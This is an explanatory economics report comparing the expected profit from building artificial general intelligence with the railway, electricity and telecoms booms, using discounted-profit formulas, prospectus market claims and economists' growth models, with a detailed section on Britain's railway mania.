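# The financial incentive to build artificial general intelligence, compared with past technology booms

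## How to measure a financial incentive

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the economically valuable work that people do. Several companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are trying to build it. Anthropic alone has raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. Many people argue that AGI would earn more than any earlier technology, because employers could spend on it some of the money they now pay in wages. Railways in the nineteenth century, electric power from the 1880s and telecoms in the late 1990s also attracted large investments on the promise of large profits. Comparing AGI with those booms requires estimating how much profit a builder can expect, what that profit is worth today, and whether it covers the cost of trying to build AGI.

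### What counts as AGI, and who gains from it

The Charter that OpenAI published in 2018 defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Economically valuable work is work that somebody pays for, so this definition ties AGI directly to money. Other definitions do not, such as the one in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), which calls a system AGI if it matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and quality of its thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues divide thinking into ten abilities, such as reasoning and the storage of new long-term memories, weight each at 10%, and adapt the tests that psychologists use on people. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These scores cannot be converted into sales, and Hendrycks and colleagues state that they are not meant to predict automation.

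They also leave out physical skills. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) points out that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, does the same when he defines AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". The omission matters for profit because employers pay people to drive, build and nurse as well as to think.

For some years, a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI attached a dollar figure to AGI. Microsoft had commercial rights to OpenAI's technology that would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. Willison (2026) traces the history of this clause in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI would meet the test for AGI only when it had systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion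 in total. At the time, OpenAI did not expect to make an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. In October 2025, the two companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any claim to AGI. In April 2026, they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to be the end of the clause.

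When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" and described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026) treats these remarks as marketing. Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* reports that AGI arrived several years ago by some older definitions, while by others today's systems still lack essential abilities. An investor can set most of this aside and use the economic definition, because profit depends on how much paid work a system can do and at what price.

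Companies, investors, staff and states stand to gain in different ways. A company earns profit from what it sells. Its investors own part of that profit and can also sell their shares before any profit arrives. Staff receive salaries whether or not their employer succeeds, and EconoFact's *Tracking the AI Boom* (2025) describes an explosion in pay for leading AI researchers. States also want benefits that profit doesn't measure. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, traces an early definition of AGI to 1997 writing on international security, which described systems "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". A government might pay for such systems even if nobody made a profit from them.

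People who build AGI may have motives besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned public share sale, describes a public benefit corporation, which is legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. The seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the general stockholder vote through a single special share that gives them no right to any money. A calculation of expected profit therefore covers only part of why people build AGI, though it does cover the part that most outside investors are paying for.

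### Value, revenue and profit

When people say what a technology is "worth", they may mean its value to society, the revenue it brings in, or the profit its builders keep. Suppose a task costs $100 by the old method and an inventor finds a way to do it for $60. Society gains $40 each time the new method is used. If the inventor charges $90, her revenue is $90, her profit is $30, and the customer saves $10. If rivals copy the method and push her price down to $62, society still gains $40, but her revenue falls to $62 and her profit to $2, while the customer saves $38.

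The economist William Nordhaus tried to measure how the gain from new technology is usually divided. His 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, compared profit margins with productivity growth in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001. He estimated that innovators kept about 7% of the gain at first, and he assumed that this share then shrank by about 20% a year as patents expired and imitators caught up. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2% of an innovation's value to society over its whole life, with estimates ranging from 1.3% to 3.3%. Customers got nearly all the rest through lower prices.

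Nordhaus's 2.2% counts only profit above the normal return on an investment, so it understates how well investors as a group did. He took the 20% from data on patent renewals because he could not determine it from his own data. The 2.2% is also an average across industries. Drug companies, he notes, appear to keep a substantial part of the value of new medicines, while farming has had very fast productivity growth without high profits.

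He then applied the estimate to the internet boom, assuming a "new economy" that made up 5% of a $10 trillion economy and had productivity growth of 15% a year. If its entrepreneurs could keep 90% of the gains, their companies would be worth $5.8 trillion more, close to the actual rise in such companies' value between 1995 and 2000. (A footnote puts the share at half, so the match is loose.) If they kept 7%, the increase would be $410 billion. The two results differ by a factor of fourteen, even though the technology and its value to society are the same in both. *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (Nordhaus 2005) attributes the bubble in those stocks to overestimating the share of gains that entrepreneurs could keep.

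Companies selling shares often start from the total addressable market, the yearly spending that a company says its product could in principle compete for. Airbnb put its own at $3.4 trillion, based on what travellers spend on stays and experiences. Anthropic's prospectus, filed in October 2026, values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year (Hindustan Times, *See How Anthropic Arrived at Its Mind-Boggling $40 Trillion Market Opportunity*). For comparison, world output in 2025 was $118 trillion (World Bank, cited in Mint, *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*). Two months before the filing, the figure in circulation was $30 trillion, which analysts already considered as much marketing as calculation (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s $30 trillion market size estimate shows how far AI’s funny numbers*).

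An addressable market is not a sales forecast, so estimating profit from the $40 trillion also requires estimating what share of the work AI will do, how far competition will cut the price, and what the computing will cost. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion, less than 0.1% of half a year's portion of the $40 trillion, and its core operations lost $693 million.

### A formula for expected profit

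Profit in ten years is worth less than profit now, and profit that may never come is worth less again. One formula makes both adjustments:

Expected profit today = chance of success × (yearly value × share kept) ÷ (discount rate − growth rate) ÷ (1 + discount rate)^(years until arrival)

The chance of success is the probability that this particular firm, rather than any firm, will have a product it can sell. Yearly value is what the technology gives society in its first year, and the share kept is the fraction of that value that the firm and its financiers receive as profit. Yearly value multiplied by the share kept gives the first year's profit. The discount rate is the yearly return that investors require for waiting and for taking risks. At 10%, $110 next year is worth $100 today, which is called its present value. The growth rate is how fast the yearly profit rises after the technology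 arrives.

Dividing by the discount rate minus the growth rate turns an endless stream of profit into a single sum. Suppose a business will pay its owners $8 next year and 2% more each year after that, and investors require a 10% return. They will pay $8 ÷ 0.08, or $100, for the business because they then get 8% in cash and 2% in growth. The last division in the formula converts the sum from its value in the year AGI arrives to its value today. The formula works only when the discount rate is higher than the growth rate, and the result grows without limit as the two rates get closer. A slightly higher growth assumption can therefore add more to a valuation than anything known about the technology.

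In an invented example, a technology would be worth $1 trillion a year to society, and a firm would keep 5% of that, or $50 billion a year. The technology is ten years away, and the firm has a 20% chance of success. Its profits would grow 2% a year, and investors require a 10% annual return.

| Case | Worth on arrival if the firm succeeds | After the 20% chance | Expected profit today |
|---|---|---|---|
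| Starting case | $625 billion | $125 billion | $48.2 billion |
| Discount rate doubled to 20% | $278 billion | $55.6 billion | $9.0 billion |
| Wait doubled to 20 years | $625 billion | $125 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Profits shrink 10% a year as rivals copy | $250 billion | $50 billion | $19.3 billion |

Doubling the discount rate cuts the result by more than four-fifths, because the rate enters the formula twice. Doubling the wait cuts it by a little over three-fifths. Doubling the yearly value only doubles the result. If the market doubled and investors also required a 20% return, the firm's prospects would be worth about $18 billion, well below their original value.

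The result has to be compared with the cost of trying. In the starting case, a firm has no financial reason to go ahead if it must spend more than $48 billion in today's money. It is easy to count the same risk twice by both lowering the chance of success and raising the discount rate to account for it. Another easy mistake is to subtract the investment after putting Nordhaus's 2.2% into the formula, since his figure already allows for a normal return on that investment.

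### Why firms invest when their industry loses money

If ten firms each spend $10 billion pursuing a market worth $60 billion to a single winner, together they spend $100 billion to get $60 billion. Yet a firm that puts its own chance at one in four expects $15 billion for its $10 billion, so it goes ahead. One or two of the firms can be right about such odds, but not all ten. EconoFact raises the possibility that AI will have a few big winners and many losers, because large size lowers costs and users attract more users. For the internet boom, Nordhaus cites government accounts in which three American new-economy industries together lost $8 billion in 2000 and lost money again in 2001 and 2002.

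A firm that stops spending may also lose the business it already has, which can cost it more than a poor return would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a claim that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 for safety and security work, and later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" (NDTV Profit, *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, 2026). OpenAI put no number on that cost and has an interest in stressing it, but a firm that believes pausing has such a cost will feel pressure to keep spending.

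Some people can also do very well even when an industry loses money overall. Suppliers are paid first. According to EconoFact, makers of advanced chips such as Nvidia had soaring profits at the end of 2025, while income from the use of AI software was still quite limited. Early shareholders who sell at the top also do well, at the expense of their buyers.

### The prize and the money to pursue it

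The possible profit from a technology depends on what it can do and on how much of the gain its builders keep. The money available to pursue it depends on lenders and shareholders, interest rates, and how much cash the builders' other businesses produce. The two can move in opposite directions. When investors become nervous, the discount rate rises, and sometimes they will not lend at any rate. In 1873, American railway companies had more bonds to sell than investors wanted to buy, and many went bankrupt, although the country still needed railways. AI shares fell in autumn 2026. On 1 December, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an Amazon conference that he expected AI progress to speed up again in 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). Altman is not a neutral judge, but AI progress could speed up even while AI shares fall.

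Investment can also surge when the prize has not changed. A boom is a surge of investment, and a bubble is a boom in which prices exceed what later profits justify, often because people buy in the hope of selling to someone else for more. EconoFact distinguishes a bubble in share prices from overbuilding, in which companies lay far more track or cable than anyone needs yet, and notes that the two usually occur together. Either can happen with a technology that proves enormously useful. Nobody can be sure of a bubble at the time, because it depends on later profits.

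The same five questions apply to each case: what profit did people expect, how much did they spend, who paid, what did investors get back, and how did it end? The results of the railway, electric power and telecoms booms are known. For the cases from the AI boom, which are Anthropic and OpenAI, the hyperscalers (the largest operators of cloud data centres, such as Amazon and Microsoft) and the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026, the answers to the last two questions are still provisional.

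## The argument that AGI offers larger profits than any earlier technology

The argument is that the market for AGI would be everything employers pay for human work in a year, because a company that owned a system able to do most paid work could sell it to every industry at once. Earlier technologies had narrower markets. A railway can earn at most what people will pay to move themselves and their goods, and a company that invents a better accounting program can earn at most what businesses will spend on accounting.

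### From one industry's budget to everyone's wages

Aguirre (2025), who wants governments to stop companies from building AGI, argues in *Keep the Future Human* that a company with a general system need not choose one sector to make products for, because it can try all of them. He says companies don't settle for AI that makes workers more productive because only AGI can "directly, one-for-one, replace workers". Few people would spend thousands of dollars a year on a productivity tool, he writes, but an employer would spend that much to replace a salary. Aguirre puts the world economy at about $100 trillion a year, with labour costs a substantial part of it, and concludes that AI companies could collect trillions of dollars a year even if they replaced only a fraction of that labour.

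He adds that companies rarely say this in public but do say it in private, though readers have to take his word for it. Some investors say it openly. Aguirre quotes the start-up investor Y Combinator, which told founders that older business software made workers a little more efficient, while AI agents would "automate the work entirely". Alex Brunicki, a partner at the investment firm Backed VC, told Nolan that the market for products that do a whole job is "essentially the labor market for that work output".

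BlueDot, an organisation that teaches courses on AI safety, estimates how much AI companies could earn. The consultancy McKinsey expects AI that helps with single tasks to add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. If AI companies collected a quarter of that, which BlueDot calls a "finger in the air estimate", they would have more revenue than Microsoft and Google combined. BlueDot also considers AI that could learn a whole job. Jobs that people can do entirely remotely account for 46% of American wages, so it reckons that AI companies could capture almost half of current wages in developed countries.

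The 46% measures how much work such a system might do, and BlueDot treats it as money the system's owner would receive. But employers would have a reason to switch only if the AI cost less than the wage.

Earlier technologies were also broader than the argument assumes. Railways carried goods for every industry, and electric motors went into almost every kind of factory. But people still had to run the machines that the motors drove. AGI would be different if employers could buy the work without hiring anyone, and the size of the profits depends on how often they could do that.

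### Russell's $13.5 quadrillion

The best-known figure for the value of AGI comes from Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*. Stuart Russell is a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook. He supposes that human-level AI gives everyone on Earth the living standard of an American at the 88th percentile, a level that he admits is somewhat arbitrary. World output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Russell treats the extra $674 trillion as a yearly income that lasts for ever and discounts it at 5%:

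$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 = $13,480 trillion

He rounds this to $13,500 trillion, or $13.5 quadrillion.

Russell warns that these are "all made-up numbers" unless someone can explain how AI would raise living standards. His explanation is that each person would produce far more. For instance, ten people might manage a fleet of a thousand self-driving taxis, each providing a hundred times as much transport as a driver does. He assumes only that AI would use existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale, without any great new inventions beyond AI itself. The last tenfold rise in output per person took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010.

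The calculation assumes no delay. If the whole gain arrived 20 years from now, it would be worth $5.1 quadrillion today at the same 5% rate. *If We Succeed* (Russell 2022) puts the gain at $9.4 quadrillion if the technology spreads gradually over ten years and $6.8 quadrillion if it spreads over twenty. These values are higher than they would be if the whole gain came at the end, because some of it arrives early. The discount rate matters more. At 10%, which is closer to what investors in risky companies require, the original sum falls to $6.7 quadrillion, and a 20-year wait cuts it to $1.0 quadrillion.

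Russell also compares the richer world with one in which output stays at $76 trillion forever. If output would have grown by 3% a year without AGI, the world would have reached $750 trillion in a little under 80 years anyway. Counting just the gain from getting there sooner lowers the figure only to about $11.6 quadrillion, because discounting gives little weight to distant years.

All these sums measure income for the whole world, and most of it would go to people who own no part of an AI company. At the 2.2% share that Nordhaus estimated for innovators, the builders of AGI would together keep about $300 trillion of the $13.5 quadrillion, or about $110 trillion if AGI took 20 years to arrive. Even a 1% chance of $110 trillion is worth $1.1 trillion. Russell's conclusion that the sums invested in 2019 were tiny compared with the prize can therefore hold even after very large deductions. It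 is much harder to defend if AGI would not raise world output tenfold.

### The markets claimed in two share prospectuses

Two companies selling shares in 2026 used similar reasoning. Anthropic put knowledge work at $40 trillion, about a third of world output, although according to Mint it did not label any figure as its total addressable market. SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, had already claimed a total addressable market of $28.5 trillion in its own prospectus.

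In *The AGI Windfall Mirage* (2026), Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology investor who researches the economics of AI at Stanford, examines how SpaceX reached its total. SpaceX lists about 80% of it, or nearly $23 trillion, under "Enterprise Application". The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion a year on software and information technology, so Graylin infers that the remaining $17 trillion or so must be the wages of office workers whom AI would replace. SpaceX may have reasoned differently, but it is hard to see what else could account for the difference.

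Graylin estimates the total pay of the world's white-collar workers at about $30 trillion, so Anthropic's figure is a third higher. The two figures may measure different things, since a person's work can be worth more than their pay.

Both companies had an obvious interest in a large number. Uber similarly claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the miles that people travel in all personal cars and on public transport worldwide. Brunicki told Nolan that professional investors treat such a figure as a kind of mission statement and build their own forecasts from a company's contracts and products, while small investors are more likely to take it at face value. Anthropic reportedly hopes for annual sales of nearly $200 billion by the end of the decade, which would be 0.5% of $40 trillion.

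### How much the prize would justify spending

Knowing the size of a market isn't enough to work out how much to invest now. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation that studies trends in AI, offers a way to do this with *GATE* (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model), a simulation of the world economy that anyone can run with their own assumptions.

In the simulation, spending on chips, data centres and research increases "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in software. With more effective compute, AI can do a larger share of the tasks in the economy, and more copies of it can work on each task, so output rises. People consume some of the extra output and invest the rest in more chips and research, which increases effective compute again.

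In GATE, an imaginary planner decides how much the economy should consume and invest each year to maximize the present value of consumption over time. The planner invests until another dollar would add only as much to future consumption, after discounting, as people would lose by not consuming it now. Because automating some tasks helps pay for automating others, heavy spending can be worthwhile before AI can do most work. The best amount depends on the user's assumptions, such as how much compute full automation requires and how well AI can substitute for people. Limits on energy and the cost of building quickly also hold investment back.

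In the basic version, the planner knows the future perfectly. Users can switch on uncertainty, so that the planner has to guess how much compute it takes to automate work and revises the guess as results come in. Epoch AI expects this to reduce investment and slow automation. A builder has to pay for a data centre even if the guess was wrong, and may do better to wait for more evidence before building the next one.

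Epoch AI used a planner to avoid making assumptions about how AI companies compete. GATE can therefore show how much spending would be worthwhile for society as a whole, which may be far more than any company could recover. Another optional setting accounts for part of this difference by making the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to others, so that it invests too little.

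### A worked estimate

To estimate what AI companies could earn, suppose the world's wage bill is about $60 trillion a year, roughly half of world output.

- AI takes over 10% of the work, for which employers now pay $6 trillion.
- Employers pay AI companies a third of the old wage cost, or $2 trillion.
- The AI companies keep 30% of this after paying for computing and other costs, which gives a profit of $600 billion a year.
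- Investors require a 10% return and expect profits to grow by 5% a year. The gap is 5%, so the business is worth $600 billion ÷ 0.05, or $12 trillion, when it arrives.
- There is a 30% chance that all this happens, and it takes ten years. The expected profit today is $12 trillion × 0.3 ÷ 1.1¹⁰, or about $1.4 trillion.

Changing one or two inputs at a time gives very different answers.

| Case | Yearly profit | Worth on arrival | Expected profit today |
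|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $600 billion | $12 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
| AI does 30% of the work | $1.8 trillion | $36 trillion | $4.2 trillion |
| Price falls to a tenth of the wage | $180 billion | $3.6 trillion | $0.4 trillion |
| Profit margin falls to 10% | $200 billion | $4 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Price and margin both fall | $60 billion | $1.2 trillion | $0.14 trillion |
| Profits do not grow after arrival | $600 billion | $6 trillion | $0.7 trillion |
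| Wait of 5 years | $600 billion | $12 trillion | $2.2 trillion |
| Wait of 20 years | $600 billion | $12 trillion | $0.5 trillion |

If AI did three times as much work, the profit would triple. If competition pushed down both the price and the margin, the profit would fall by 90%. The wage bill is $60 trillion in every row, so its size alone is a poor guide to the profit.

The $1.4 trillion is also the combined expected profit of all sellers, before subtracting the cost of developing AGI. A company that expected to win a fifth of the market would expect $280 billion. People familiar with Anthropic's share sale expect investors to value that company alone at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, according to Mint. Some of that value comes from products Anthropic already sells, but buyers at that price would also need to believe that AI will do more work than the starting case assumes, that it will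 do the work sooner, or that prices will fall less.

The starting case is already generous to sellers, who keep 13% of the $4.6 trillion that society saves each year after $1.4 trillion in computing and other costs. If they kept only Nordhaus's 2.2%, the expected profit today would be about $230 billion.

### Would prices hold up?

Graylin argues that most of the gain will go to the businesses that use AI and then to their customers. If AI helped bakeries make ten times as much bread, he writes, competition would push the price of a $4 loaf towards $0.40, and the same would happen to legal advice or computer code. He also cites a study of 51 successful AI projects that he wrote with two colleagues. The median productivity gain was 71% in companies where AI worked alone and passed hard cases to people, and 30% where people had to approve its work. The study attributed the difference to how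 the companies organised their work, never to the AI model they used, which suggests that companies could switch AI suppliers without losing much. It doesn't show how the companies and their AI suppliers divided the savings, and because it covers only successful projects, it can't show how often projects fail.

Wages could fall too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model an economy in which machines gradually learn to do every task, and find that wages collapse as full automation approaches. An AI company would then have to compete with people willing to work for less, so today's wage bill overstates what it could charge. Graylin adds that workers are also customers. He cites a model by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas in which each company that replaces its staff loses only a small part of their former spending and its competitors lose the rest, so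 companies can end up automating more than is good for them as a group.

Defenders of the wage-bill argument can reply that people buy more work when it gets cheaper. Nolan reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July 2026. Graylin, discussing an earlier point in this rise, attributes it largely to customers rushing to try a new tool that had no close substitute. He expects growth to slow and the price to fall. Extra use can make up for lower prices for a while, he says, but demand for anything eventually levels off. Nobody can yet tell from a few months of very fast growth which view is right.

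Profit could also move from the companies that train AI to the owners of the computers that run it. Korinek and Suh suggest that computing power may earn very high returns while it is scarce, possibly for a long time. Once enough data centres exist, it would earn the same return as any other equipment. If they are right, early owners of computing power would profit much more than later ones.

### Would the remaining human work limit the gains?

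Many jobs combine tasks that cannot easily replace one another. If AI drafts a building design in seconds but a person still has to inspect the site, inspections limit how many buildings get finished. Economists call a task like this a bottleneck.

In the formula that Korinek and Suh use for output, tasks that are poor substitutes limit the gains from automation. If the elasticity of substitution is one half and AI does half of the tasks in unlimited quantities, output only doubles when everyone else stays in the same job. It quadruples if all the people whom AI displaces move into the remaining tasks. Income flows to whatever is still scarce. As the automated half becomes more plentiful, its share of all spending falls towards zero, so even a company that automated half the economy could earn little revenue from it.

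In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo replies that true AGI would not leave bottlenecks in place. He assumes that computers can do any work if they have enough computing power, and that the supply of computing power keeps growing. He separates essential work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from work that need not expand. Producing energy and delivering goods are essential in this sense, while crafts and hospitality are not. If only people did some essential task, its price would keep rising as everything else became plentiful, until automating it became profitable. All essential work is therefore eventually automated. Output then grows as fast as computing power, and the share of income that goes to wages falls towards zero.

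This is a much larger prize than any in the worked estimate, but in Restrepo's model it goes to the owners of computing power. He assumes perfect competition, so the developer of an AI system earns no special profit. He also describes where an economy ends up but not when it gets there, which matters because at a 10% discount rate, a dollar of profit 30 years from now is worth about six cents today. Restrepo has been a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council since May 2025, which he discloses.

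The economist Tom Cunningham, who used to work at OpenAI, defends the idea of very fast growth in an unfinished draft, *Taking AGI Literally*. He defines AGI as able to do everything people can do, including physical work through robots, so any bottleneck means that AGI has not arrived yet. He imagines 100 million machines that can each replace a worker, with the number doubling every year, so that potential output soon doubles every year too. Even if businesses adopted the machines slowly, closing only 3.5% of the gap between actual and potential output each year, he calculates that actual output would more than double within about five years, because potential output would by then be 32 times higher. He thinks regulation would slow this growth less than people expect, since the reward for getting round the rules would be enormous.

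Cunningham also raises a point that bears on BlueDot's 46%. Companies can already hire people overseas to work online for low pay, yet such work is a small part of the economy. If cheap remote labour were worth as much as the wage-bill argument assumes, one might expect companies to buy more of it. He answers that low-paid remote workers are not as good as well-paid ones. That is plausible, but it means an AI company's systems have to match the well-paid workers before it can compete for most of the money.

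Some customers may prefer people to machines. Korinek and Suh find that if society kept enough jobs for humans, such as those of priests and judges, wages could keep rising even when machines were able to do everything. Cunningham doubts that the preference is strong, because for 200 years people have been giving up handmade furniture and live musicians for cheaper machine-made alternatives. Raw materials may be a harder limit. In another of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, scarce minerals eventually stop growth.

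### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated task by task how much AI would add to the economy. Graylin reports his conclusion that AI will raise total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and equipment) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and probably by less than 0.53%. Applied to world output of $118 trillion, 0.66% is about $780 billion a year. In the starting case of the worked estimate, which also takes ten years to arrive, AI saves $4.6 trillion a year, about six times as much. If AI companies kept the same 13% of Acemoglu's gain, they would earn about $100 billion a year between them, which would be a good business but not one of unprecedented size.

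The usual reply is that Acemoglu estimated the effect of AI that does a limited set of tasks, so his estimate would be of little use for predicting the effect of a system that could do all of them. Cunningham makes this point about several economists who expect modest growth, and says their forecasts depend on AGI being decades away. The disagreement is then mostly about how likely AGI is to be built and how long that will take, and the size of the wage bill doesn't help estimate either.

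Forecasters remain cautious even when asked to assume very capable AI. Graylin describes a 2026 survey by Ezra Karger and colleagues that included a "rapid" scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median forecast for annual growth in the American economy from 2025 to 2050 was 3.5% among economists and 5.3% among AI experts. At the higher rate, output would be about 3.6 times larger after 25 years, compared with the tenfold rise in Russell's calculation. Cunningham finds these answers hard to reconcile with standard economic models, because the scenario is close to his own definition of AGI. The forecasts may be low partly because the scenario covers only "most" tasks, and a few that AI still can't do would be enough to create bottlenecks. Every group in the survey thought the rapid scenario less likely than the slower ones.

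## Railways in Britain and the United States, 1830s to 1870s

Britain's first modern passenger railway, the Liverpool and Manchester, opened in 1830. Engineers had developed steam railways to haul coal slowly over short distances, and the demand for fast passenger travel surprised most railway enthusiasts. Promoters soon proposed lines between other towns. They needed an Act of Parliament for each one, because only Parliament could force landowners to sell. In the mid-1830s, Parliament authorised 59 new railways with a planned capital of about £36 million (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*).

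Promoters of these lines promised dividends of 10% to 15% a year, when government bonds paid about 3% and investors thought 5% a good return on shares. They had little evidence beyond the results of one or two early railways. Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician at the University of Minnesota who has written at length about Britain's railway manias, argues in *This time is different* (2010) that the gamble still paid off. His *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010) reports a comparison of forecasts that six large railways made in 1836 with their results in 1843. The railways cost £11.6 million to build instead of the forecast £5.7 million. Revenue was 80% of the forecast and profit 89%, so the return on capital was 4.5% instead of 10.3%.

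By 1844 the average return on shareholders' capital across the industry had reached about 5%, and a few lines were paying dividends of 10%. The promised returns had been so high that costs could double and most investors would still be satisfied.

### Part-paid shares and calls

Investors could pay for railway shares in instalments. Someone who subscribed for a £50 share in the 1830s might put down a deposit of £2, and in the 1840s the usual deposit was 10%. As building went on, the company asked for the rest in "calls" of £3 or £5 every few months. A shareholder who did not pay a call could lose the share or face a lawsuit.

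A small deposit magnified gains and losses. Suppose an investor has paid £5 on a £50 share, and buyers come to expect the finished line to be worth £55 a share. The part-paid share should then sell for £10, twice what the investor paid. If buyers expect the line to be worth only £45 a share, the part-paid share is worth nothing, because its owner still owes £45. If they expect £40, the owner would have to pay someone £5 to take it. Around 1840 some people did pay buyers to take their railway shares.

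Campbell (2013) argues in *Deriving the railway mania* that part-paid shares amplified the boom of the 1840s because they let investors finance many schemes at once. The Economist counted schemes in 1844 and 1845 with a total capital of £692 million, for which the deposits came to £78 million. Later calls for more of the capital pushed share prices down, probably in part because some holders had to sell shares to raise the cash.

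Calls also kept money flowing into railways long after the excitement had passed. In June 1835, a London and South Western Railway share on which £10 had been paid sold for £5.50. Odlyzko calculates that an investor who kept the share, paid every call and took up every further share the company offered would have paid in £95.50 by the end of 1843, almost twice the £50 first expected. The investor's shares would then have been worth £172. The dividend for the second half of 1844 was equivalent to 9.7% a year on all the money invested.

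The London and South Western did better than most lines, but its shareholders might well have stopped paying if they could have chosen again each year. They had already invested large sums and were legally bound to pay more. Their only way out was to vote to abandon the project, which railway shareholders almost never did in the 1830s.

### The mania of the 1840s

The success of the lines from the 1830s made railways look like a safe investment just as harvests improved and interest rates fell. Promoters made 63 applications to Parliament in 1843, 199 in 1844 and another 562 by the end of 1845. Many other schemes never got as far as applying. In November 1845, The Times published a list of 1,263 new projects that would need £563 million, about eight times what the lines already open had raised. Even enthusiasts admitted that most of these would never get through Parliament.

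Odlyzko's figures show how far building lagged behind the excitement.

| Year | Miles authorised | Money invested | Miles open | Revenue per mile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | £4.8 million | 2,044 | £2,202 |
| 1844 | 805 | £5.0 million | 2,148 | £2,328 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | £13.1 million | 2,441 | £2,499 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | £30.0 million | 3,036 | £2,470 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | £43.9 million | 3,945 | £2,129 |
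| 1848 | 371 | £33.1 million | 5,345 | £1,833 |
| 1850 | 8 | £13.1 million | 6,621 | £1,918 |

British railway share prices peaked in July 1845, two years before railway spending did. In 1847, railway companies spent nearly £44 million, almost all of it from individual investors, while the government's total budget was about £50 million. That year the companies employed about twice as many construction workers as the British Army had soldiers.

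Railway share prices began to fall in the autumn of 1845, as interest rates rose and a poor harvest and potato blight hurt the economy. Two years later, a banking panic threatened the financial system. The Times blamed railways for taking money that other businesses needed, but railway investment fell only a little. Shareholders still expected dividends once the lines opened. Share prices did not reach their lowest point until late 1849, after companies had cut dividends sharply and the public had learned of false accounts at companies run by George Hudson, the most famous railway chairman of the day. Those false accounts seem to have begun only after the mania ended, so they can't explain why investors had put in so much money.

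Between 1844 and 1848, Parliament approved about 9,800 miles of new railway. Companies had built a little over half that distance by 1852.

### Why the new lines earned so little

Promoters hired "traffic takers" to predict how much a line would earn. They counted the coach passengers who travelled between the towns at each end and usually assumed that a railway would double the number. The method worked well for the lines of the 1830s, mostly by luck. Many more people took trains than expected, but they made shorter journeys, often between stations in the middle of the line. The two errors roughly cancelled out, and by 1845 revenues were within 5% to 10% of the forecasts.

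Railway managers talked about passenger numbers, which were well above forecast, and said much less about revenue. One pamphlet listed 13 railways that had carried 230% of the expected number of passengers in 1846. People therefore believed that traffic had "exceeded the most sanguine expectations" and that the traffic takers, who made these forecasts, were cautious. When traffic takers forecast profits of about 7% for the lines of the 1840s, investors treated this as a minimum and hoped for 10%. In August 1846 the chairman of the London and North Western Railway said he personally thought its 10% dividend might not last. Shares of the old London and Birmingham, which had just become part of the company, fell from about £235 to £223 within two days.

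The forecast return of 7% was itself far too high. According to Odlyzko, construction cost about 50% more than planned, running the trains took 50% of revenue instead of 40%, and revenue was 30% to 40% below forecast. A line expected to cost £100 and earn £7 a year would have needed annual revenue of £11.67. If its revenue was 35% lower, at £7.58, and half of that went on running costs, it would have made £3.79 a year on an investment of £150, a return of 2.5%.

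Rival lines were part of the trouble because they split the traffic, which the traffic takers' method did not fully allow for. Established companies also bought or leased new lines that earned less than their existing ones.

An investor could have spotted the problem in August 1846 by adding up the railways' plans, which showed that the industry would have at least £200 million of capital by 1850. Paying 10% on that would have required a profit of £20 million a year. If running costs took 40% of revenue, the industry needed to take in £33 million a year, more than five times the £6.1 million it had collected in 1845. Its revenue was still only £26.4 million in 1860. Odlyzko points out that critics at the time argued mainly about whether the country could afford to build so much so fast, and hardly ever asked whether enough passengers would come.

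### Were the investors naive?

Campbell and Turner analysed two lists of subscribers to new railways, which Parliament printed in 1845 and 1846, and found that women and clergymen contributed very little of the capital. Merchants provided 30.7% of it, and gentlemen, military officers and nobles provided another 34.3%. At least 30.6% of subscribers in Scotland already held bank shares. Victorian satirists and many later historians had instead described the railway mania as a time when widows, clergymen and clerks threw away their savings.

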